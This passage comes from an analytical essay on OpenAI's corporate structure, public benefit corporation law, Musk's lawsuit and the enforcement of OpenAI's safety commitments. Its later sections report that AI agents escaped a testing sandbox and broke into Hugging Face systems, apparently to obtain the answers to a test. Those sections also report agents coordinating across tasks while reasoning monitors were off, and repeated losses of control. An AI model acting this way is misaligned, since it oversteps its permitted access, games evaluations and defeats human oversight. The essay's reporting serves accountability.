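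Removing the caps could be worth a lot to Microsoft. Under the old terms it could collect at most $92 billion, not counting the yearly increases in its largest cap. At a $500 billion valuation for OpenAI, a 27% stake would be worth $135 billion, and its value would grow with the company. The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps in return for a stake that has value even if profits never exceed them.

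The Foundation holds only 26% of the shares but can appoint every director, as Gioino explains in her article on Fried's paper, so it formally has far more control than its stake suggests. In her earlier article, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026), Gioino writes that the nonprofit ceded 74% of control, but that figure describes ownership. Fried expects the present board to avoid drastic action and says that Altman himself selected it.

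The mission statement in the nonprofit's tax returns changed at about the same time. Gioino lists six versions for 2016 to 2024. In the return for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, which came out in November 2025, it was only to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

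Most of the attention went to the missing word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, who first noticed the change, thinks it will be harder to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither organization's mission mentions it. Fried considers the deletion less consequential because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety, and the Foundation can veto decisions on those grounds. Gioino overstates the contrast a little when she says that "safely" was in every earlier filing. Her own list has the adverb only in the 2022 and 2023 returns, although the earlier ones all mention "safe" AI. The new sentence is also close to the one in the 2018 OpenAI Charter.

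The other deletion got less notice. Every return until then had described the mission as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", the closest the tax filings came to the warning that OpenAI gave its investors. Removing the phrase probably took away nobody's right to sue, because a description in a tax return probably never created one. But the phrase would have been hard to defend by then, because OpenAI had just told an attorney general that it had to change its structure to get money from investors.

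### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk asked a court to undo much of this. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, after founding xAI. His November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims. He dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, and Fortune (2026) reports that only two claims remained.

Musk's first claim was breach of charitable trust. He said he had given the money for a specific charitable purpose, on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear but allowed the claim to go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The second was unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had profited from the breach in a way the law should reverse. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping them.

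Musk was suing as a donor, so the case did not depend on what OpenAI had told investors. His lawyers argued that OpenAI had moved its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit company and left the nonprofit as a "shell". They also said that after the $10 billion Microsoft deal in 2023, OpenAI abandoned its commitments to safety and open source and enriched insiders. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit arm, and that his gifts had no conditions attached and so created no trust for him to enforce. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported these arguments.

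Musk sought remedies that could have required OpenAI and Microsoft to hand over as much as $150 billion to the nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. The Ringer (2026) reports that the time limits for the two claims were two and three years. The judge did not have to follow the advisory jury's finding, but she accepted it at once and dismissed the case. The claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the charitable-trust claim.

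The verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, what its terms were, or whether OpenAI had broken them. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business. OpenAI therefore won the case without a ruling that it had kept to its mission. The verdict also does not support Musk's statement after the trial that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that the only question was when.

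Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that this would be difficult, because when Musk's time to sue ran out was a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026). Appeal courts are generally reluctant to reopen such findings. In July Musk won an order that could lead to a hearing for his separate antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that the judge has been sceptical of those claims. They concern competition, so they are unlikely to settle anything about the mission.

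The time limit can make a mission hard to enforce when an organization changes in steps, as OpenAI did with a capped-profit company in 2019, larger Microsoft deals later and ordinary shares in 2025. A donor may have little harm to show at the first step, and by the time the harm is plain, the period for suing over the earlier steps may have passed. California's attorney general had refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, so he could rely only on his own claims as a donor.

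### Did the clause fail?

OpenAI warned investors that its mission came first so that their money would not decide what the company did. The warning may have worked only as long as investors had no strong reason to object to it. When the nonprofit's board first used its power against their wishes, it had to back down within five days. Investors then made new funding conditional on a different structure, and they got one.

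Another interpretation is that the clause worked as law until the people who held rights under it agreed to change it. No investor won damages over Altman's removal or over the company's failure to maximize profit. If investors could have sued successfully or replaced the board, they would not have needed to bargain for a restructuring. They had to offer billions of dollars for it, and the nonprofit ended up with 26% of the company and the right to appoint the company's directors. Investors in an ordinary start-up would have begun with much of what OpenAI's investors had to negotiate for.

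The second reading describes the law more accurately, but the word "agreed" leaves out important circumstances. The nonprofit's board consented after losing the directors who had been most willing to defy investors, and when refusing might have cost the company close to $28 billion. That is still consent, and companies often renegotiate under pressure. But it means the clause offered the least protection when OpenAI most needed cash, which is also when mission and money are likely to conflict most sharply.

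The second reading also attributes to the clause some effects that had other causes. Ordinary corporate law would have allowed the board to fire Altman. The nonprofit's control kept investors from replacing the directors, and the attorneys general's authority over charities probably helped to preserve that control in 2025. The warning itself had a narrower effect. As far as anyone can tell, it made it very hard for investors to complain in court that OpenAI had not pursued a profit.

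In the release-delay case, a lab on OpenAI's 2023 terms would face little legal risk from waiting six months. If it had enough cash for a year, it might face no further obstacle. But if it had to raise $40 billion during those six months, investors could refuse to pay unless it released the model immediately. This would break no promise, because the warning never committed them to invest again. The managers could refuse, and perhaps they should. But they could also sincerely convince themselves that a lab without money cannot make AI safe for anyone, and release the model.

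## What does a public benefit corporation charter require of directors?

When OpenAI Group PBC replaced the old LLC in October 2025, its directors came under Delaware's statute for public benefit corporations (PBCs), which already applied to Anthropic's. The LLC's operating agreement had ranked the mission above profit, but the statute only requires directors to balance the two, along with a third interest. (OpenAI's certificate adds a ranking on questions of safety and security.)

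### Three interests in no order

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the state's rules in eight short sections, and ordinary corporate law applies to a PBC wherever they don't change it. Section 362 requires the company to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate. Almost anything qualifies, since a benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders'. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, gives its benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

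Section 365 sets out the board's main duty, which is to manage the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. At an AI lab, these correspond fairly closely to returns, safety and the mission. Because the second interest is separate from the third, directors have to consider the people their models might harm even if the company's stated public benefit has nothing to do with safety.

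Unlike a mission-primacy clause, section 365 does not rank or weight the three interests that directors must balance. Directors may decide against any of them in a particular case, including safety, provided they have taken it into account. No rule limits how often they may decide against the same interest.

The rest of section 365 protects the directors. They owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Directors must therefore weigh the safety of the public, but they owe the public no duty under this statute. A director satisfies her fiduciary duties to stockholders and the company if her decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition rules out only decisions that no sensible person would approve. This standard is very close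 to the business judgment rule.

The "disinterested" requirement is also easier to meet than it sounds. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, unless the same holding would create one in an ordinary corporation. A founder with shares worth billions can therefore vote on whether to release a profitable model. By contrast, OpenAI's 2019 rules barred nonprofit directors with a financial stake from such votes.

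Finally, if directors have no conflict of interest, their failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the certificate provides otherwise. Before 2020 a PBC had to write this rule into its certificate, but now it applies by default. An ordinary exemption from damages can therefore cover the failure, so a stockholder who proved it would usually collect nothing from the directors. She could still ask a court to block the decision, but that would be of limited use if the model was already public.

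### What the company has to report

Section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders, at least once every two years, a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the objectives the board has set, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and the board's own assessment of how well the company did.

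The company doesn't have to publish any of this. It can choose to require publication, more frequent statements or third-party certification in its certificate or bylaws. Other states can be stricter. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada requires a yearly outside assessment and a published report.

OpenAI went beyond Delaware's minimum by agreeing with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its for-profit company would report publicly on its progress at least once a year. But *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026), from New York University's Grunin Center, notes that the commitment includes no required metrics, no method for choosing them and no external benchmark. OpenAI could therefore comply with a report that mostly described its successes.

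### Who can sue

Under section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need only own 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

In a large private company, the 2% rule excludes nearly every shareholder. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion after the restructuring. That stake was 26% of the company, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion and the smallest stake that could support a lawsuit was worth about $10 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft easily meet that threshold, but few others could. The Foundation can also replace the directors, so it has little need to sue them.

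A stock market listing greatly reduces the stake stockholders need to sue. Anthropic's last private funding round, in May 2026, valued it at $965 billion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026), so stockholders then needed about $19 billion of its shares to sue. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). At that price, the $2 million threshold comes to about 24,100 shares. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which lowered the number to about 20,600.

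A group worried about AI safety could plausibly raise $2 million, or find stockholders willing to join it. But many such suits are derivative, meaning that a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, and the plaintiff in a derivative suit generally must have owned stock when the directors made the decision. Stockholders who think the directors have sacrificed too much profit have the same right to sue, and in most companies they probably outnumber stockholders worried about safety.

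Not For Private Gain wrote in May 2025 that nobody had enforced a PBC's mission in any reported case since Delaware passed the law more than ten years earlier. This may be because boards take the duty seriously, but it may also be because suing was difficult and investors had little reason to do it. Few people could meet the threshold for suing while almost all PBCs were private. Those who could had usually invested to make money, and they would have had to prove that no sensible person would have made the directors' choice.

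People whom the company endangers cannot sue under the statute, however badly the directors balance competing interests, so they need to use another law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups describe AI agents that escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies under California's unfair competition law. The plaintiffs could use the same law against Google and Meta, which are not public benefit corporations, as against OpenAI and Anthropic.

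### Balancing in the release-delay case

In the release-delay case, waiting six months costs investors $10 billion and prevents 90 expected deaths, or about $111 million per death prevented. When deciding whether a regulation is worth its cost, the Department of Transportation and other US agencies have in recent years valued preventing a death at somewhat above $10 million. On that basis, preventing 90 deaths is worth about $1 billion. A PBC board that released the model immediately could present this arithmetic and say that it had considered everyone's interests and found the delay too expensive.

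A board that waited could also defend its decision well. Agencies derive their figures largely from how people respond to small, scattered risks, for example from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. In the release-delay case, a single event might kill a million people who had no say and received no extra pay. It would also do a great deal of damage besides the deaths. These are reasonable grounds for paying much more than the usual amount, and a court would almost certainly accept them.

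Both boards would be well within what section 365 allows. If the danger were ten times as great, waiting would cut the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The delay would then prevent 900 expected deaths at about $11 million each, and the agencies' figures would roughly support it. Directors who still released the model would have a weaker case, but they could point to the medical research it would speed up, and some sensible people would probably agree with them. If the danger were ten times greater again, each death prevented would cost about $1.1 million. Directors who released the model might then lose in court, if a stockholder with enough shares sued in time.

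The balancing duty therefore rarely determines the decision, but it does change which reasons directors can give. In the original case, directors of an ordinary corporation who wanted to wait would have to argue that the delay was worth $10 billion to the company. PBC directors could write in the minutes that they were waiting because a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people was too high. If PBC law had existed when eBay sued craigslist's directors, a charter of this kind would have helped the directors on this point.

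This is useful mainly to directors who already want to be careful. Michael Dorff, a law professor who wrote a book on the form and signed the Not For Private Gain letter, calls statutes of this type good tools for reinforcement but not for enforcement. Joo (2026), in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, agrees but considers this a more serious weakness than Dorff does. At best, Joo writes, the statutes help companies that want to behave responsibly. Defenders of the form reply that the duty can affect how a board thinks. *A Strong First Step* argues that directors who take balancing seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not only its effect on profit. This is plausible, but it depends on directors taking balancing seriously.

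### When someone offers to buy the company

The form makes a bigger legal difference when a company is for sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter in an Associated Press interview (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). In his view, Twitter's directors would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing Musk's offer, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police the public square, because he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. A public benefit charter is meant to let directors refuse such an offer.

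Gadinis states the ordinary rule rather strongly. A Delaware board that has not decided to sell can usually turn down an offer if it honestly believes stockholders will do better by keeping their shares. But the directors in his example object only that the buyer would be bad for the public, and an ordinary board cannot refuse a very good price for that reason alone.

A PBC's directors could consider the public benefit when choosing between bidders, even in a cash sale, and accept less money from a buyer who promised to keep the six-month delay.

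Susan Mac Cormac, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Do Public Benefit Corporations Live Up to the Hype?* (2024), goes further, saying that "in many cases" a PBC board must refuse a higher bid if it believes the buyer will not maintain the public benefit. It is unclear who would enforce this duty. Only stockholders have standing to object, and they would be getting the higher price. Section 365 would also protect directors who had weighed the matter properly and decided to sell.

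Stockholders may also refuse the lower price. They normally have to approve a merger, and a rejected bidder can ask them to elect a board that will take its offer. So a PBC board's freedom to turn down a higher offer depends on who can replace the directors.

### How a company leaves the form

A Delaware company stops being a PBC by amending its certificate of incorporation. The board must propose the amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it. Stockholders can't start the process themselves, but in most companies they can elect directors who will.

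Until 2020, a company needed the approval of two-thirds of its shares to stop being a PBC. Becoming one was also harder, because the Delaware General Assembly's original act let stockholders who objected demand appraisal, in which a court decides what their shares are worth and the company pays them that amount. Delaware then removed both rules, which helped established companies become PBCs but also made the commitment easier to undo. The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon wrote that stockholders' new freedom to abandon the form raised the question of what value the statute provides to a corporation.

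A company can restore a high threshold by writing one into its certificate. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) examined the certificates of all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that had not yet made an acquisition. Only four required more than a simple majority to give up PBC status. Of the other fifteen, thirteen required a supermajority to change some other part of the certificate, so their lawyers evidently knew how to write such a clause.

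At OpenAI, the Foundation must also give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any change in the mission set out in the company's certificate, according to the Grunin Center. Leaving the PBC form would presumably count as such a change. The notice requirement gives the attorney general time to decide whether to intervene, but not a veto.

Musk's AI company xAI dropped its benefit corporation status without any such warning. Musk set it up in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, with the aim of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It gave up that status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites state records. Musk was in litigation with OpenAI over its mission at the time. A year later, Fortune (2025) still described xAI as a public benefit corporation.

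xAI was private and under different law, so its exit is not a test of Delaware's rules. But Delaware's rules would have been no great barrier to a founder who controlled most of the votes, and even the old two-thirds requirement only protects a mission if more than a third of the votes belong to people who want to keep it.

### How these companies behave

Little evidence exists about what PBCs do differently, partly because researchers have trouble finding them. The Grunin Center could verify public records in only 13 jurisdictions, which together had close to 7,000 benefit corporations. It found no comprehensive public list in Delaware, although it expects Delaware to be among the states with the most benefit corporations. Delaware PBCs also need not publish their statements to stockholders, so outsiders often cannot learn whether a company is a PBC or whether it keeps its promises.

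Dammann compared 17 of the 19 listed PBCs with 340 ordinary corporations, matching each PBC to 20 Delaware companies of similar size that had been public for as long. The PBCs' certificates limited stockholder lawsuits just as much as the ordinary companies' certificates did, and none made it easier to sue over the public benefit. The PBCs' boards and their environmental, social and governance ratings were essentially indistinguishable from those of the ordinary companies.

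Dammann also found some signs of commitment. Nine of the 19 companies had share classes with unequal voting rights, which can protect a mission from outside investors as long as the founders believe in it. Twelve were certified, either directly or through their subsidiaries, by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental performance. Counting the supermajority clauses as well, 16 of the 19 had at least one of these features. Companies whose law firms had more experience with listed PBCs tended to have stronger certificates of incorporation. Dammann concludes that the PBC form is still developing and that lawmakers should wait before tightening the rules.

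That may be right, but these features are weaker evidence than the total of 16 suggests. Founders of ordinary technology companies also often keep extra votes for themselves, and B Lab certifies only what a company has already done. The study measures how firmly companies have committed themselves in writing, not how they act when keeping the commitment becomes expensive.

Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, studied investment in PBCs and found that the form was gaining acceptance among investors as able to earn an adequate return. They suspected that PBC status was only a secondary factor in venture capitalists' decisions. This is encouraging for founders who worry that a public benefit charter will deter investors, but it may also mean that investors don't expect the charter to cost them much.

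The best-known listed PBCs have not faced choices like those of an AI lab. Ortutay names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, which went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and converted in 2021. Warby Parker gives away glasses, and Lemonade donates part of its leftover premiums to charities that its customers choose. Veeva's stated purposes are to make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs. These activities mostly fit with running a profitable business, and none of the three companies is known for giving up a large part of its value for its public benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

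In early 2026 the US Department of War offered OpenAI and Anthropic each a contract that gave it considerable discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused because it wanted protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed with an additional restriction, and maintains that its contract has stronger safeguards than the one Anthropic was negotiating. The Grunin Center infers that the PBC form did not constrain the companies in this case. Both boards could say they had balanced the interests involved, and OpenAI could also argue that working with the government served its mission.

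Anthropic's refusal shows that a PBC can turn away an important customer on principle. But an ordinary board could probably have done the same under the business judgment rule, and the decision had commercial benefits as well as costs. In the days after OpenAI announced its deal, iPhone uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded AI app.

Lévesque (2026) takes a harsher view in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, which compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. She concludes that all three ultimately resolve any tension in favour of their financial interests, whatever their legal structure. "Any" seems too strong, since Anthropic risked a serious government penalty when it refused the contract, whatever it later gained in downloads. Her broader point is harder to dismiss, because all three need enormous amounts of capital and compete for the same customers.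 With so few companies to compare, it is difficult to tell how much of their behaviour comes from their charters and how much from the people who run them.

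## What does OpenAI's present charter require on safety, and has it been followed?

OpenAI's directors have the same balancing duty as those of any other Delaware public benefit corporation, except on safety and security issues. On those issues they may consider only the mission, so they must ignore what a decision would cost stockholders.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this rule in October 2025, when they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. The California Attorney General (2025) put the terms in a memorandum of understanding with the OpenAI Foundation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments.

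### What directors must leave out

Under the memorandum, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation must require the board to "consider only the Mission" on these issues. Directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also covers the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board that can require safeguards or halt a model's release. OpenAI has thus adopted the kind of clause that Laster discussed only in principle, and it is unclear how a court would apply it.

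Like other mission-primacy clauses, the rule gives priority to the mission, not to safety itself. Directors who honestly think a quick release would do humanity more good than harm can approve it without breaking the rule.

A public benefit corporation's board normally weighs the interests of people its conduct affects as well as the mission. On safety, the words "or any other interest" bar OpenAI's directors from considering those interests separately. These people still count under the mission as part of humanity, so this will seldom matter. But if a release put a few thousand people at serious risk while helping millions a little, ordinary balancing might have given those few thousand more weight.

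OpenAI dropped "safely" from the version of its mission in its tax returns, but the deletion probably did not change what directors have to consider. Directors may consider only the mission, and the memorandum keeps the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology".

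### Where safety ends and business begins

Directors may give stockholders' financial interests almost any weight they like, except on "safety and security" issues, where those interests count for nothing. When money and safety conflict, the outcome will therefore usually depend on whether the decision is a "safety and security" issue.

The decision to release a model that might cause a disaster is clearly a safety issue, but many earlier decisions also affect how safe that model will be. Suppose the board has $2 billion to spend and must choose between more secure testing facilities and more computing power for training. If this is a safety issue, the directors must consider only which choice better serves humanity. If it is an ordinary budget decision, they can choose the computing power because it will earn more, and a court would almost certainly accept that. Promising a customer a launch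 date or deciding how many people to hire to monitor experiments raises much the same question.

The memorandum does not define the phrase. It says only that the rule applies to all actions and decisions of SSC members in that role, and to the company's board on "such matters". So there is a good argument that the rule covers any question the committee takes up, but that argument does not extend to questions that never reach the committee.

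In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI had still not published its own interpretation of the rule. The contract giving the SSC its approval right and the 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority were not public either. The group asked whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A military contract could easily fall inside or outside the rule, since it brings in revenue and also affects how people use the models. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the group had already regretted that the rule did not expressly cover lobbying.

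Without a published definition of "safety and security", outsiders cannot tell whether the rule covers most of what OpenAI does or only the final check before a release. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep parts of the contract confidential, but publishing this definition would hardly help an attacker.

### The Foundation's powers

The memorandum gives the Foundation and the attorney general several powers to back up the rule.

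| Power | Who holds it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the company's directors | Foundation alone, through its Class N shares | The Foundation's board may choose to give up the shares |
| Remove the company's directors | Foundation | Other stockholders can remove directors too |
| Approve changes to the mission, sales of material assets and changes that harm the Class N shares | Foundation | Lasts only while it holds Class N shares |
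| Require safeguards or halt a release | SSC | The contract is unpublished |
| Receive 21 days' notice of some major changes | California's attorney general | No veto |
| Enforce the memorandum in court | California's attorney general | No fixed penalties |

Investors cannot appoint directors, but Not For Private Gain points out that they can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If that means two-thirds of all shares, and the Foundation votes its 26% against, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support the removal. The group estimates that fundraising in March 2026 may have cut the Foundation's stake to 22.3%, which would lower that figure to about 86%, and new share sales make removal a little easier in general. Because the Foundation would also choose the replacements, it would be easier for investors to remove a director for being cautious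 than to get a reckless one appointed.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. The committee's chair cannot be a member of the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its members regularly get. The committee can stop a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

Neither the list of changes that need the Foundation's consent nor the list of changes that require notice names the safety rule. Both lists cover changes to the mission, and the consent list would also cover the rule if the rule is in the certificate's article on public benefit. Either way, the memorandum calls for the rule, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's written agreement, so removing the rule quietly would be legally risky.

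The Foundation also has money at stake. Besides its existing shares, it holds a warrant that gives it more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the Foundation favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

### A delay under the safety rule

In the release-delay case, a board with OpenAI's certificate is not allowed to count the $10 billion that investors would lose, so the cost per death prevented is irrelevant. The directors have to compare 90 expected deaths with the good the model would do for humanity in those six months. If they think the deaths outweigh the good, they must wait, whereas ordinary corporate law and the balancing duty would only have allowed them to wait.

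The SSC could also order the delay itself, even if the company's board disagreed. The memorandum sets no limit, so the SSC would not need to show that 1 in 10,000 exceeded one.

But managers could still consider money as a means to the mission. If all stockholders share the loss in proportion to their holdings, the Foundation's 26% stake would lose $2.6 billion, which it could otherwise have spent on curing diseases. If it could save one life for every $1 million, that money would save 2,600 people, far more than the 90 the delay is expected to save. Managers could also argue that the company needs revenue to pay for safety research or keep up with less careful rivals.

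The rule's wording probably excludes the first argument, because the Foundation is a stockholder and the $2.6 billion is its pecuniary interest. The wording is less clear about the second. The company's need for money is different from its stockholders' interest in a return, and OpenAI has argued before that it must raise capital to serve its mission. If a court accepted this argument freely, the rule would restrict very little, since nearly every dollar OpenAI earns could help the mission. A sensible reading would allow directors to consider a real threat to the company's survival, but not a general preference for more money.

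### What an attorney general can do

People endangered by a release cannot enforce the rule themselves. The attorneys general can act on the public's behalf, and they don't need to own shares to do so, unlike the stockholders who can enforce the balancing duty. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the OpenAI nonprofit's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

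Disputes over California's memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The attorney general could presumably ask that court to order OpenAI to comply. Not For Private Gain adds that both attorneys general can use their general power over charities against the Foundation's directors. They could intervene if those directors kept company board members who were undermining the mission, or if the SSC allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

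Such a case would be hard to prove because the rule governs directors' reasons. A board that released a model for the money could write in its minutes that humanity needed the model soon, and some directors might have both reasons. An attorney general would need emails, testimony or a decision so reckless that no honest concern for the mission could explain it.

The memorandum gives California's attorney general some ways to monitor OpenAI. Members of the Foundation's mission committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. The 21 days' notice applies to changes to the mission, changes of control and any weakening of Class N rights, and the period starts only once the attorney general has all the material facts. The attorney general can also hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense.

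However, the state has its own economic interest in OpenAI. According to the memorandum's opening pages, OpenAI's presence in California provides thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay in California alongside its commitments on safety and charitable assets. This interest gives the attorney general a reason to avoid driving the company away, although he has still sued it.

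### Two formal delays

The best public evidence that the SSC uses its powers is the testimony of its chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review. He also said the company had not pushed back.

Not For Private Gain found this encouraging and rated OpenAI as compliant on the SSC's power to halt releases. But nobody outside OpenAI seems to know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Kolter's quoted answer gives no dates, and the SSC existed before the restructuring, so one or both delays may predate the safety rule. A three-day delay to finish paperwork would also be much weaker evidence of the committee's independence than a three-month delay that made the company miss a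 major launch.

The lack of pushback could mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything very expensive.

Its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. The company must provide the personnel and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. So a shortage of staff would suggest that the Foundation has not asked for enough, unless it asked and the company refused. (The agreement on these services is not public, and the SSC may be getting help from company employees that outsiders don't know about.)

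Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so it would be unfair to read this as a complete account of the Foundation's role. But his description fits awkwardly with the fact that the Foundation's committee is supposed to overrule the company on safety.

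### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction.) Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. They accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, which concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data or its services.

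OpenAI had missed several warnings. Not For Private Gain, drawing largely on OpenAI's own reports, says staff noticed agents on separate tasks communicating with each other as early as May, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI made a repair and resumed the tests three days later. After the attack, the company took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

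Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the safety rule, partly because of this incident. It is fair to raise the question, but a bad outcome does not show that anyone considered stockholders' financial interests. The people who let the tests continue may have misjudged the danger. They also seem to have been employees, while the rule applies to directors and committee members.

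The stronger criticism concerns oversight. The SSC is supposed to review safety practices during model development as well as at release, and these failures lasted for about two months. If the committee knew about them and did nothing, it owes a full explanation. If nobody told it, its power to halt a release was of little use, because the harm occurred during testing, before any release. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish what the committee knew beforehand.

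OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri defended the company by telling the Associated Press that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

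This argument has some merit. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious. The comparison helps answer the charge that OpenAI is unusually careless. It is a weaker answer to the charge that OpenAI neglected its own commitments, because Meta never promised two attorneys general that its directors would disregard money on questions of safety.

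### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the attack to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If Bonta can prove that the directors' own decisions reflected those priorities, he will have much of what he needs to show a breach of the safety rule.

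Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

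Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so he can win without proving what OpenAI's directors considered. The memorandum doesn't bar such a suit, because he expressly reserved all his other rights when he signed it.

He wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants' penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count far more violations, and the other remedies could cost much more. An order to make testing safer would probably matter most to the public.

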